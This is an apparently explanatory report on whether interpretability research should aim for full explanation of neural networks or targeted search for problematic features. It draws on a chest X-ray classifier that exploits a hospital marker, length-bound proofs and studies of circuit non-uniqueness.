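# What neural network interpretability should aim for: full explanation or finding problematic features

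## The two goals and the terms they use

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a network until its answers fit a large set of examples. Because they don't write the network's behaviour directly, it can work well without anyone knowing how. Researchers have pursued two goals. The goal of full explanation is an account that people could use to work out everything the network does. The goal of targeted search is to find particular problematic features, confirm them and, if possible, remove them, without explaining the rest of the network.

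### An X-ray classifier that reads the hospital's marker

A medical case illustrates the difference. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a network on images from both places and measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were not part of its training data. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital got 0.861 on the two-hospital test.

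A network can therefore improve its predictions a lot by identifying where an image came from, and the images contain enough information to do this. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct on more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heat maps showed that this network responded strongly to a metal token in the corner of the image, which technicians place on the patient to mark left or right.

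Those heat maps come from the network trained to identify the hospital, so they show that the token could serve as a clue, but not whether the pneumonia network used it. Better evidence that pneumonia networks use the hospital's identity comes from training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were split between the two sites. When both sites had equal pneumonia rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the hospitals used in training and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

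The running example, slightly simplified from this case, is a pneumonia classifier that scores well partly because it detects a hospital's token. The link between token and disease is a spurious correlation, meaning one that holds in the training data but not in the task itself. Newer systems have the same problem. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model for images and text that was given the task of telling normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the concepts it relied on most was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which show that a doctor already suspected illness.

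A full explanation of the pneumonia classifier would account for every score it gives, whether the score came from the token, the lungs or both, whereas a targeted search would find the token.

### Weights, activations, features and circuits

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. The network in the pneumonia study had 6,963,081 of them. Activations are the numbers the network computes, layer by layer, as it scores a particular X-ray, so they differ from one X-ray to the next.

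A feature is a property of the input, or of the situation, that a network represents internally and can use in its computation. A cloudy patch in the lung can be a feature, and so can the token, if some pattern in the activations tracks it. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the pattern is rarely a single neuron. Researchers usually look instead for a direction, a fixed weighted combination of many activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from more than a dozen organisations, states that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

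A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. In the running example, a circuit might lead from detectors of bright edges, through a detector of the token, to a higher pneumonia score. Sharkey and colleagues list the usual tests for such a claim. The circuit should be faithful, meaning it behaves as the whole network does on the task; minimal, meaning it has no unnecessary parts; and complete, meaning it includes every part of the network that matters to the task.

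### Tools for looking inside

Ablation means removing or neutralising part of a network to see what changes. If someone ablates the token detector and the scores of Mount Sinai patients drop, the network was using it. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, as Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*. They studied a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and has components called attention heads that determine which patches it draws information from. One of its 144 heads stood out because, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays, it gave the top-left corner, where hospitals stamp text, more than twice the attention it gave the centre. When they painted over the text with plausible tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by half in those images and hardly changed in the others.

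Then they switched the head off in a version of the network that other developers had trained to diagnose chest disease. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had focused on the corner and in 5.2% of the rest, a difference well within what chance would produce. When they switched off three suspect heads together, the diagnosis changed in 9.8% and 11.7% of images, respectively. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that other parts of the network carry the same information. They may be right, but the painting-over experiment measured where the head attends, not the diagnosis, so the results are equally consistent with a classifier that never relied much on the text.

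A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect one property. To probe for the token, they would label X-rays by whether they show it, then test whether the probe can sort them correctly using only the activations. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues add that a probe can only find a concept someone has already thought to label.

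Even a probe for the disease itself can fail to identify the cause of a pattern. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, attached 17 probes at successive depths of a chest X-ray model and compared the probes' confidence across groups of patients. In a comparison of two makes of scanner, confidence jumped in the early layers, which would fit a shortcut based on scanner noise. But the images from one make also have an "R" in the corner, and the probes' confidence could not show whether the noise or the letter caused the jump. That group also included only four patients with the disease.

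A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to break activations into many features, few of which are active at once. People or language models then inspect the features and name them. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained one with 12,288 features on a chest X-ray model, with 64 active at a time. They kept the 120 features that best separated patients with a collapsed lung from patients without, and asked a language model to describe each one and judge whether it was real evidence of disease. The features included chest drains, heart-monitor leads, the black strip at the edge of the image, and burned-in text with side markers. The burned-in text resembles the token in the running example, and nobody had labelled it beforehand.

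Most of what a sparse autoencoder produces is harder to interpret than that. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, applied one to MAIRA-2, a model that drafts X-ray reports, and obtained 16,384 features. A language model described each feature, and they tested whether the description predicted when the feature would be active. Only 288 features, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75 on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5, and 46% scored below 0.5. The language model saw no images, only text, so the true share of interpretable features may be higher. Coverage is the share of a network's features or behaviour that a method accounts for. Coverage of 1.8% is a poor start on a full explanation, but it could be enough for a targeted search if a feature for the token is among the 288.

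Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations to strengthen or weaken one feature. Subtracting the token's direction from the X-ray classifier should lower the scores of patients whose images contain the token, without changing anyone else's. In practice, steering also changes things it shouldn't. When Bouzid and colleagues strengthened a feature for describing findings without reference to earlier images, the comparisons disappeared from a report, as intended. When they strengthened a feature for notifying a doctor by telephone, the model added a collapsed lung to another patient's report. Even with the best feature they tried, only 11.3% of reports showed the intended change and no others.

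### One decision, one behaviour, a whole model

People who ask for an explanation of a network may want very different amounts of detail. If a doctor asks why a network gave one patient a high score, "because of the token" could be a good answer. Sharkey and colleagues associate this kind of question with older interpretability work, which produced heat maps and similar tools for explaining single decisions.

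A later line of research studies how a network solves a general class of problems. It aims to explain a behaviour, such as the classifier raising its scores for images from Mount Sinai, and the explanation might be a circuit. Explanations of single decisions do not simply add up to an explanation of a behaviour. The token may determine the score for one patient but make no difference for another whose lungs are plainly diseased. Even many such cases do not give a rule that applies to the next patient.

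Explaining a whole model is a larger task still. The network in the pneumonia study also predicted eight other conditions, including hernia and emphysema. A full explanation would have to cover all nine for every kind of image, including kinds no one has tried. Targeted search mostly works at the level of behaviour. It follows one feature across many images and ignores the rest of what the network does.

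### What would count as success

In an early survey, *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) described a tension within the first goal between making explanations interpretable and making them complete. An explanation is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to understand and uses vocabulary meaningful to them. It is complete to the extent that it describes the system accurately, so that someone can anticipate its behaviour in more situations. They pointed out that one can always give a perfectly complete explanation of a neural network by revealing every parameter and mathematical operation.

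For the X-ray classifier, that would mean printing nearly seven million numbers and the arithmetic that combines them. ResNet, a popular image classifier of the time, has about 50 million parameters and performs some 10 billion operations per image. Someone could calculate every score exactly from the X-ray classifier's printout, but a radiologist could read it for years without learning about the token. The explanation "It looks for cloudy patches in the lungs" is easy to understand but wrong about many patients. Gilpin and colleagues treated the two scales as a trade-off and wanted researchers to judge a method along the whole curve between them. They also worried that people's preference for simple explanations would favor persuasive systems over transparent ones.

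The goal of full explanation is to achieve both sides of the trade-off at once. It would be met if someone with the explanation could take any X-ray, from any hospital, and work out what score the network would give and why. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals with it. The first part of this definition comes close to full explanation, and the second covers finding problematic features.

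Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, were early in separating the two goals. They set aside "a complete characterization of the model's decision process" and aimed at model debugging, which they defined as helping designers uncover unexpected behaviour. Their method made a network's last layer sparse enough for people to inspect. They called debugging an intermediate goal, so they did not rule out full explanation. Several laboratories have changed direction since this paper and the 2018 survey were published.

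For targeted search, success on the X-ray classifier would come in stages. Researchers would first identify the token as a feature the network uses, then confirm this by painting the token out of the images or ablating its feature and seeing the scores change. If the feature can be removed, the repaired network would then do about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals whose data it was trained on. Researchers would not need to explain how the network recognises pneumonia to do any of this.

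Finding problematic features requires a standard for what is wrong. A person who knows what pneumonia is has to judge whether the token is a legitimate feature, because the weights alone don't show this. The same is true of a harmful feature, meaning a learned feature that drives behaviour the developers or users judge unacceptable. Full explanation needs no such standard, since it covers proper and improper features alike.

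A search can also find a real fault but miss other features that cause the same problem. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. If a team reported the token and erased it, the network could still use the texture of the image to sort patients by hospital.

### Three questions to put to a problem

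It helps to check whether a goal is well posed before asking how far anyone has got towards it. In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard proposed that a well-posed mathematical problem meets three conditions: a solution exists, there is only one, and it changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Predicting how heat will spread through a metal bar meets all three. Working out the bar's earlier temperatures from its present ones fails the third, because a tiny measurement error can produce a wildly different answer. Mathematicians can often make such a problem well posed by adding an assumption, for instance that the answer must be smooth.

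Hadamard was writing about the equations of physics, and applying his test to interpretability is this reference's own device. For the full explanation of the X-ray classifier, the questions become these:

1. Does an account exist that is true to every score and still short enough for a person to use?
2. If two teams each produce an account that predicts the scores, do the agreed criteria single out one of them? If they do, the explanation is identifiable. If not, one team could credit the token and the other the image border, with equal right.
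3. If the hospital retrains the network on almost the same images, does the explanation stay almost the same?

The same questions apply to targeted search, but they concern the fault instead of the whole network. There may be no fault to find, and retraining may remove or move a fault that was found earlier. Uniqueness matters less here, because if two teams find different faults and ablation confirms both, the hospital needs to fix both.

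## What a complete explanation would be, and whether a short one can exist

A complete account of a network always exists if it can be any length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that every network has a "straightforward explanation", a record of each arithmetic step from an input to the output. For one patient of the X-ray classifier, the record would be a formal proof that this image gets this score. Like a printout of the weights, it would be no use to a radiologist, because it doesn't show which steps matter.

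### Explanations answer someone's question

Which steps matter depends on what someone wants to know. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that an explanation answers a why-question, and that a why-question has a contrast, often unspoken. "Why did this patient get a high score?" can mean "why high instead of low?" or "why this patient and not the one in the next bed?" If both patients had their X-rays at Mount Sinai, the token may explain why both scored higher than patients at the NIH, but it can't explain why one scored higher than the other. The context also determines what kind of fact is relevant. A doctor probably wants to know about the image, while an engineer may want to know about the training data.

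The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this view into AI research with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of work in philosophy and the social sciences. Miller concluded that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. They also expect one or two causes rather than the whole causal chain.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly conclude that the best explanation of a neural network depends on which concepts the reader already has and what the reader wants to use the explanation for. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a coarser account than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's view that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that people must also choose how to measure precision. An account of the X-ray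 classifier that predicts most scores to within 0.1 might be a page long, but one that predicts every score to six decimal places would have to reproduce a lot of noise.

The request to "explain this network" is incomplete until someone specifies a reader, a purpose and a level of precision. A full explanation is meant to avoid this problem by answering all such questions at once. Targeted search starts with a fairly specific question, such as what, other than disease, raises the scores of Mount Sinai patients.

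### What the law asks for

European law has had to settle what counts as an explanation of a single decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted those words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness too low. The agency told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court ruled that this did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at her score.

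A second Austrian court then appointed an expert to help decide what the agency should hand over. The expert's minimum list included the woman's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With that material, someone could work out the agency's score for almost anyone, so the expert was asking for something close to a full explanation.

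The CJEU chose a different standard, a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles rather than disclosure of the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The court said in a press release that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, and suggested telling the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is the kind of contrastive explanation that van Fraassen and Miller describe.

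Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a related right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right covers decisions a human makes based on an AI system's output, whereas the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those made without a human.

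Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, but a recent amendment complicates its use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several parts of the Act but, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, left the general starting date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, while the EU AI Act's *Article 113* sets later dates for some provisions, including the main rules on high-risk systems in Chapter III. For the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, those rules, including the ones that classify a system as high-risk, start only on 2 December 2027, so it is unclear how much anyone can demand under Article 86 before then.

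Neither law requires an explanation that would let someone work out every decision a system makes. A hospital could tell a patient, "Your score was high because of a marker on the image, and without it the score would have been low." That explanation would be short and, if true, useful. A credit agency can check such a statement against its own formula. The developers of a neural network may have no formula they can read, so they need some interpretability research even to explain one decision honestly.

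### Three versions of full understanding

A sceptic about the larger goal can ask what full understanding would enable a person to do. If it means that one person can answer any question about a network without handing the question to another machine, the obstacle is that a large language model has absorbed more detail about the world from its training text than anyone can keep in mind.

A defender could relax the requirement so that the person only has to be able to answer any particular question, given plenty of time, by looking up the relevant part of the network. But it's hard to know which part is relevant. Someone who says that the token raises the classifier's scores is also claiming that nothing elsewhere in the network cancels the effect when, say, the patient has a pacemaker. To be certain, they would have to check the rest of the network, and would again face all the detail they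 had hoped to avoid.

The defender could then give up certainty and ask only for answers with much better support than cruder methods provide. Two properties of real networks make even this difficult. One is self-repair. When researchers ablate a component, later components often make up for part of the loss, so the experiment understates what the ablated component did. The other is that some attention heads, called negative heads, lower the score of an answer that the rest of the network raises. A circuit that omits them can look complete while missing part of what determines the output. If the goal is well-supported answers to particular questions, it also becomes unclear how it differs from the goal of targeted search.

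One reply is that researchers can make progress towards full understanding without a precise definition of it. AI developers improved their models quickly without agreeing on what general intelligence is, because they had benchmarks and could write harder ones. Interpretability researchers can likewise measure how small a circuit is and how well it performs when they ablate everything outside it. In late 2025, every existing method still scored zero on the strictest measures researchers could devise, so the methods could improve a lot before the lack of a definition limited progress.

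This reply defends the research better than it defends the goal. Measures of progress can show that one explanation is better than another without showing that a complete one exists. The comparison with benchmarks is also imperfect. A model that solves 60% of a set of problems is useful for those problems, but an explanation that covers 60% of a network gives little assurance about the rest, and that assurance is one of the main reasons for wanting a full explanation.

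### Faithfulness and the conjecture of Explanatory Optimism

The usual test of an explanation compares only its outputs with the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness and propose that researchers aim for a stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness. It also requires the intermediate values that the explanation predicts at each layer to closely match the network's activations there, for inputs of a chosen kind.

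Suppose one account of the X-ray classifier is based on the token and another on the border of the image, and both predict the same scores. Both are then behaviourally faithful, but if the activations vary with the token and not the border, only the first can be explanatorily faithful.

They think there is something for an explanation to match because some networks do well on new data. A network that had only memorised its training examples could not do this, so the networks that do well must have picked up regularities, and an explanation should recover their internal computations over those regularities. They also make the further claim that these computations determine a single correct explanation.

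The definition makes faithfulness measurable, which partly addresses the complaint that the goal is vague. But full explanation is still not well posed, because a record of every arithmetic step is perfectly faithful. The explanation must also be short and use concepts that people can grasp, and being able to measure faithfulness doesn't guarantee that such an explanation exists.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this gap and call the assumption that would fill it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for an intelligent system's behaviour, at least within some class of systems that remains to be defined. The weak form is that people can understand most important behaviour. Both forms would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect a network's behaviour but which nobody could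 translate into human terms.

They expect a suitable explanation to be in natural language or another readable format. Its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and should not depend on the number of possible inputs. They offer no argument that the principle is true, but they say the field's success depends on at least the weak form, and that researchers should consider changing direction if someone disproves it.

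### A proof about length

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that four conditions cannot all hold: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. The paper defines each condition mathematically, and the definitions are easiest to follow in terms of bits.

- **Complexity of the environment.** Let $x$ be an input and $y$ the right output. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest computer program that prints $y$ when given $x$. A million digits of pi have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list them.
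- **Performance.** Let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the AI gives to the right output. Its surprise is $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$, the logarithm of a standard measure called perplexity. The surprise is 0 bits if the AI is certain of the right output, 1 bit if it gives it a probability of one half, and about 20 bits if it gives it one in a million.
- **Shortness.** Let $|e_x|$ be the number of characters in an explanation of what the AI does with input $x$, and let $L$ be the largest number of bits needed to store one character. For plain English text in the ASCII code, $L$ is 7.
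- **Complete faithfulness.** A fixed program must be able to read the explanation and calculate the AI's probability for every possible output, as accurately as anyone asks.

With averages taken over inputs and right outputs, written $\mathbb{E}$, the theorem is:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L|e_X| + 2\log_2(L|e_X|+1)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[C(Y \mid X)\big] + c$$

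Here $c$ is a negative number that does not depend on the AI, the input or the output. The second logarithm is small, so the AI's surprise plus the length of its explanation must be roughly at least as large as the complexity of the right outputs.

The proof treats the explanation as part of a compressed file. Someone with the input, a completely faithful explanation and the program that interprets it can calculate the probability the AI assigns to each output, then give short codewords to likely outputs and long ones to unlikely outputs. A standard method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, gives the right output a codeword at most 4 bits longer than its surprisal under the AI's probabilities.

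A fixed decoder can therefore print the right output from the explanation followed by this codeword. By definition, no program that prints this output is shorter than $C(y \mid x)$, so the explanation and the codeword together cannot be much shorter either. The small logarithmic term accounts for marking where the explanation ends, and $c$ accounts for the lengths of the decoder and the interpreter.

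An explanation has to be long when the right outputs follow no short rule and the AI gets them right anyway. In Suzuki and Wang's example, the environment always returns one fixed string that no short program can print. An AI that has learned the string has no surprise, so a completely faithful explanation of it must be about as long as the string's shortest program. Fresh coin tosses are also complex, but the AI can't predict them, so its surprise is as large as their complexity and its explanation can be as short as "it guesses". Suzuki and Wang show that the inequality implies nothing about the explanation's length if the environment's entropy, its average unpredictability, replaces Kolmogorov complexity.

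Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can measure whether a real environment is complex enough for the theorem to matter. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that language is complex enough, because programs wrote poor text until large language models arrived, which suggests that no short program can write good text.

### How long the explanation has to be

The theorem gives very different results for different kinds of output. The following calculations were done for this report and are not in Suzuki and Wang's paper.

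The X-ray classifier's answer about pneumonia is either yes or no. A program that prints "yes" needs only a few bits, whatever the X-ray looks like, so the right answer has very low complexity. The inequality then holds even when the explanation's length is zero, so the theorem doesn't rule out a short explanation of one diagnosis. A completely faithful explanation, in Suzuki and Wang's sense, could be as short as "the probability is 0.9". It would describe the output exactly but leave out the token, which a doctor would want to know about.

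Suppose a model writes a report about an X-ray that is 1,500 characters, or 10,500 bits, long. A program can always print the report by containing a copy of it, so the report's complexity can't be much more than 10,500 bits. For one output, therefore, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the output. Anyone who can read the report can read an explanation of that length.

The result is more severe when one explanation has to cover many outputs. Suppose a network correctly answers a million questions whose answers are independent 20-bit facts, with no rule connecting them. If we treat the list of questions as a single input and the list of answers as a single output, the output has 20 million bits. Fewer than one such list in $10^{30}$ can be shortened by more than 100 bits, because there are far fewer short programs than lists.

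A global explanation is one that covers every question. Adding an instruction to apply it to each question in turn makes it an explanation of the whole list, so it must also be about 20 million bits long. Suzuki and Wang note only that a global explanation must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single input, which would give a minimum of 20 bits here.

The required length depends on how accurately the network predicts the facts. If it gives each right answer a probability of one half, its total surprise is a million bits, and the explanation needs about 19 million bits. If it spreads its probability evenly over all possible answers, its total surprise is 20 million bits, and the required length falls to zero.

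Twenty million bits is about 2.9 million characters at 7 bits per character. With the figures Suzuki and Wang use for English, 4.6 characters per word and 238 words per minute, that is about 620,000 words, or only 44 hours of reading. But a large language model presumably knows far more than a million facts, and the number of bits required grows in proportion to the number of independent facts.

The same method gives a much lower minimum length for an explanation of a classifier. The pneumonia study had 158,323 images, and a yes or no for each takes at most 158,323 bits, the equivalent of about 4,900 words. The true minimum could be far lower, since the labels depend partly on what diseased lungs look like. The proof therefore makes full explanation look much less achievable for a language model that has stored a vast number of facts than for the X-ray classifier. The theorem doesn't rule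 out a short explanation of the classifier, though one may still not exist.

### Is a long explanation necessarily useless?

Suzuki and Wang assume, without defining interpretability, that any explanation beyond a certain length is uninterpretable, and they show that complete explanations are often longer than that. A person reading day and night could read about 4 billion bits in a year. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 56 billion bits, even when each weight is rounded to 8 bits, so reading them once would take about 14 years.

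Long texts can be easy to understand if they are repetitive, but repetitive texts also have short equivalents. Suzuki and Wang give the example of the string "01" repeated a million times, which a single line of code can print. So if no short faithful explanation exists, no long and repetitive one exists either.

Their answer doesn't cover a telephone directory, which is long, has no short equivalent and is easy to use. Someone with a table of the network's million answers could likewise predict its answer to any question by looking up one row. That would satisfy the first part of Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding, the ability to predict behaviour on arbitrary inputs. But to confirm that no row contains something dangerous, they would have to read all million. Length is therefore a fair stand-in for interpretability when someone needs to rule things out, but a poor one when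 they only need to look up individual answers.

Tools could help with the reading. The strong form of Explanatory Optimism explicitly allows people time, memory devices and cognitive tools, and a search program could check a million rows in seconds. This works when someone can state precisely what to search for. Deciding whether any row is harmful requires judgement, so the tool for that will probably be another neural network. The person then has to trust a second system they don't fully understand, and the most ambitious version of full understanding excluded that kind of delegation.

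An explanation can also be shorter if its reader already knows some of the facts. "The network names the right capital for every country" is a short sentence, and anyone with an atlas can use it to predict nearly two hundred answers. The theorem accounts for this through the constant $c$, which depends on the length of the program that interprets explanations. If that program contains an atlas, the explanation can leave out the capitals. This is a mathematical counterpart to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's point that explanations depend on their reader. But prior knowledge shortens the explanation only where the network agrees with it, so the explanation must still spell out the network's errors and anything it has learned that nobody else knows.

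A short explanation isn't always a good one. The instruction "Take this untrained network and train it on these images with these settings" could in principle let someone who has the images reproduce the X-ray classifier exactly, but it doesn't help anyone find the token. Suzuki and Wang's measure ignores how long a calculation takes, which they name as a limitation. We wouldn't say that someone understands the network if they could predict a score only by repeating the training.

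### What partial explanations leave out

Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for an application. They also want regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. This seems right for networks that have stored many unconnected facts. But Suzuki and Wang's proof covers only completely faithful explanations, so it doesn't show how much faithfulness has to be given up. They leave limits on nearly faithful explanations to future work.

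A short explanation might give up very little. For the network with a million facts, an account of how it recognises a question, finds the stored answer and writes it out could be a few pages long if it omitted the answers. This account would be almost complete if judged by the share of the mechanism it describes, but almost worthless if judged by the share of outputs it predicts, which is zero. Someone who fears that the network treats some users' questions differently would learn a lot from it, while someone who fears that it has memorised a recipe for a weapon would learn nothing. This is an example of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's point that people have to choose how to measure precision, and that the choice depends on their purposes.

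Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle has a similar problem. They expect that the length of a good explanation does not grow in proportion to the number of parameters, but the length of a complete explanation must grow that way if the number of independent facts that networks store does. They can avoid the conflict by saying that individual facts are not "important" in the sense of their principle. Then someone has to decide what is important before explaining the network, much as someone who does targeted search has to decide what would count as a fault.

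### Finding a short explanation

Even where a short explanation exists, researchers have to find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat this as a separate matter, since their principle is only about whether explanations exist. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham stated many versions of the search for a circuit as exact mathematical problems about multilayer perceptrons, simple networks made of stacked layers. They then asked how fast the required computation grows with the size of the network.

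Muhumuza and Kalenzi studied a vision transformer with 144 attention heads. One way to find the smallest set of heads that gives the same diagnosis as the whole network is to test every possible set, but there are $2^{144}$ of them, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, and each additional head would double that number. A cleverer method might avoid most of those tests.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that, for many of the problems, no efficient method works on every network, assuming that P is not equal to NP, a standard conjecture in computer science. Many remain hard even if one accepts an approximate answer, or if certain features of the network or the circuit stay small. These results concern the worst case, and networks produced by ordinary training may have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find, just as many problems that are hard in theory are often easier in practice. But even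 then, a method that does well on some networks isn't guaranteed to do well on the next.

Adolfi and colleagues also found that some less ambitious problems are tractable. One is to find a circuit that gives the right output and has at least one necessary component, though others may be superfluous. To see why this is easier, suppose someone switches off the 144 heads one at a time in a fixed order. If the diagnosis is different once all of them are off, it must change at some step. The heads still on just before that step form a working circuit, and the head switched off at that step is necessary to it. After checking the two ends, repeatedly halving the range of steps in which the change must occur would locate such a step in about eight tests. A different order could produce a different circuit.

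## Whether the explanation is unique and stable

If switching off the same heads in a different order can produce a different working circuit, a network may have several explanations that pass the same tests. In that case, the tests can't single out one explanation. The most direct check is to list every candidate explanation and count how many pass, but researchers can do this only for very small networks.

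### Listing every explanation of a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks that compute simple logical functions. Their main example is XOR ("exclusive or"), whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Explaining it means identifying which logic gates it combines, such as AND, OR and NOT, and which neurons act as each gate. Many combinations of simpler gates compute XOR, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both are".

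Researchers usually look for such explanations either by finding a circuit and then interpreting it, or by proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

For the circuit-first method, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, without the rest of the network. A circuit's error is the share of inputs for which its output differs from the whole network's. They found 85 circuits with zero error.

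Méloux and colleagues then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in these circuits. More than one gate can fit the same neuron. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs might have an activation of 0, 1 or 2. If we count any activation above 0.5 as a "1", the neuron is an OR gate. If we put the cutoff at 1.5, it is an AND gate. They rejected an interpretation only if it left some later neuron with no gate that fitted. The perfect circuits had 535.8 acceptable interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total.

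The algorithm-first method starts with a proposed algorithm and uses a stricter test, interchange accuracy. Suppose the algorithm is "at least one input is 1, and not both are", and someone thinks a certain neuron computes the first half. They run the network on a source input, say (1, 1), and record that neuron's activation. Then they run it on a base input, say (0, 0), but overwrite the neuron with the recorded value. They make the same swap in the algorithm. "At least one" is now true because it comes from the source, and "not both" is true of the base, so the algorithm's output changes from 0 to 1. If the neuron really does this job, the network's output should change to 1 as well. Interchange accuracy is the share of all such pairs for which the outputs agree:

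$$\text{interchange accuracy} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\,\sum_{s \in X}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{network}(b, s) = \text{algorithm}(b, s)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $b$ is the base, $s$ is the source, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs after the swap agree and 0 if they don't. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 ways to map one or the other onto the network's neurons with a perfect score of 1. These included mappings for both algorithms.

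These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. For one circuit in a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. Two of them differ only in the gate they assign to the output neuron. Both gates negate one incoming signal, but one ignores the second signal while the other requires it to be 1. The gates give different results only when both signals are 0, which never happens in that circuit. If we trace the gates through every pair of inputs, the 24 interpretations assign only six patterns of 0s and 1s to the neurons. Some of those six still conflict, because the same neuron can stand for either "the inputs are not both 1" or "neither input is 1", depending on the cutoff.

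When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. To keep the search manageable, the researchers counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network, so the true numbers for the circuit-first method are higher.

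Networks that learned more logical functions at once had fewer explanations, up to four functions, with no clear change after that. This gives some reason to hope that large networks, which do many things, are less ambiguous than tiny ones.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. They listed the circuits in its last few layers and found 3,209 that reproduced the output of those layers. Combining any of these with all of the earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network, so the whole network also has at least 3,209 working circuits. The problem therefore doesn't depend on artificial inputs. But the part they searched was only three neurons wide, like the XOR network, so this is weak evidence about large networks.

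### Two pathways to the same answer

Redundancy is one source of the ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses it with a simple example. Two internal components, $A$ and $B$, each copy an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1.

For the X-ray classifier, $X$ could be whether the image comes from Mount Sinai, $A$ a detector of the token, and $B$ a detector of the image's texture. The classifier raises the score if either detector is active.

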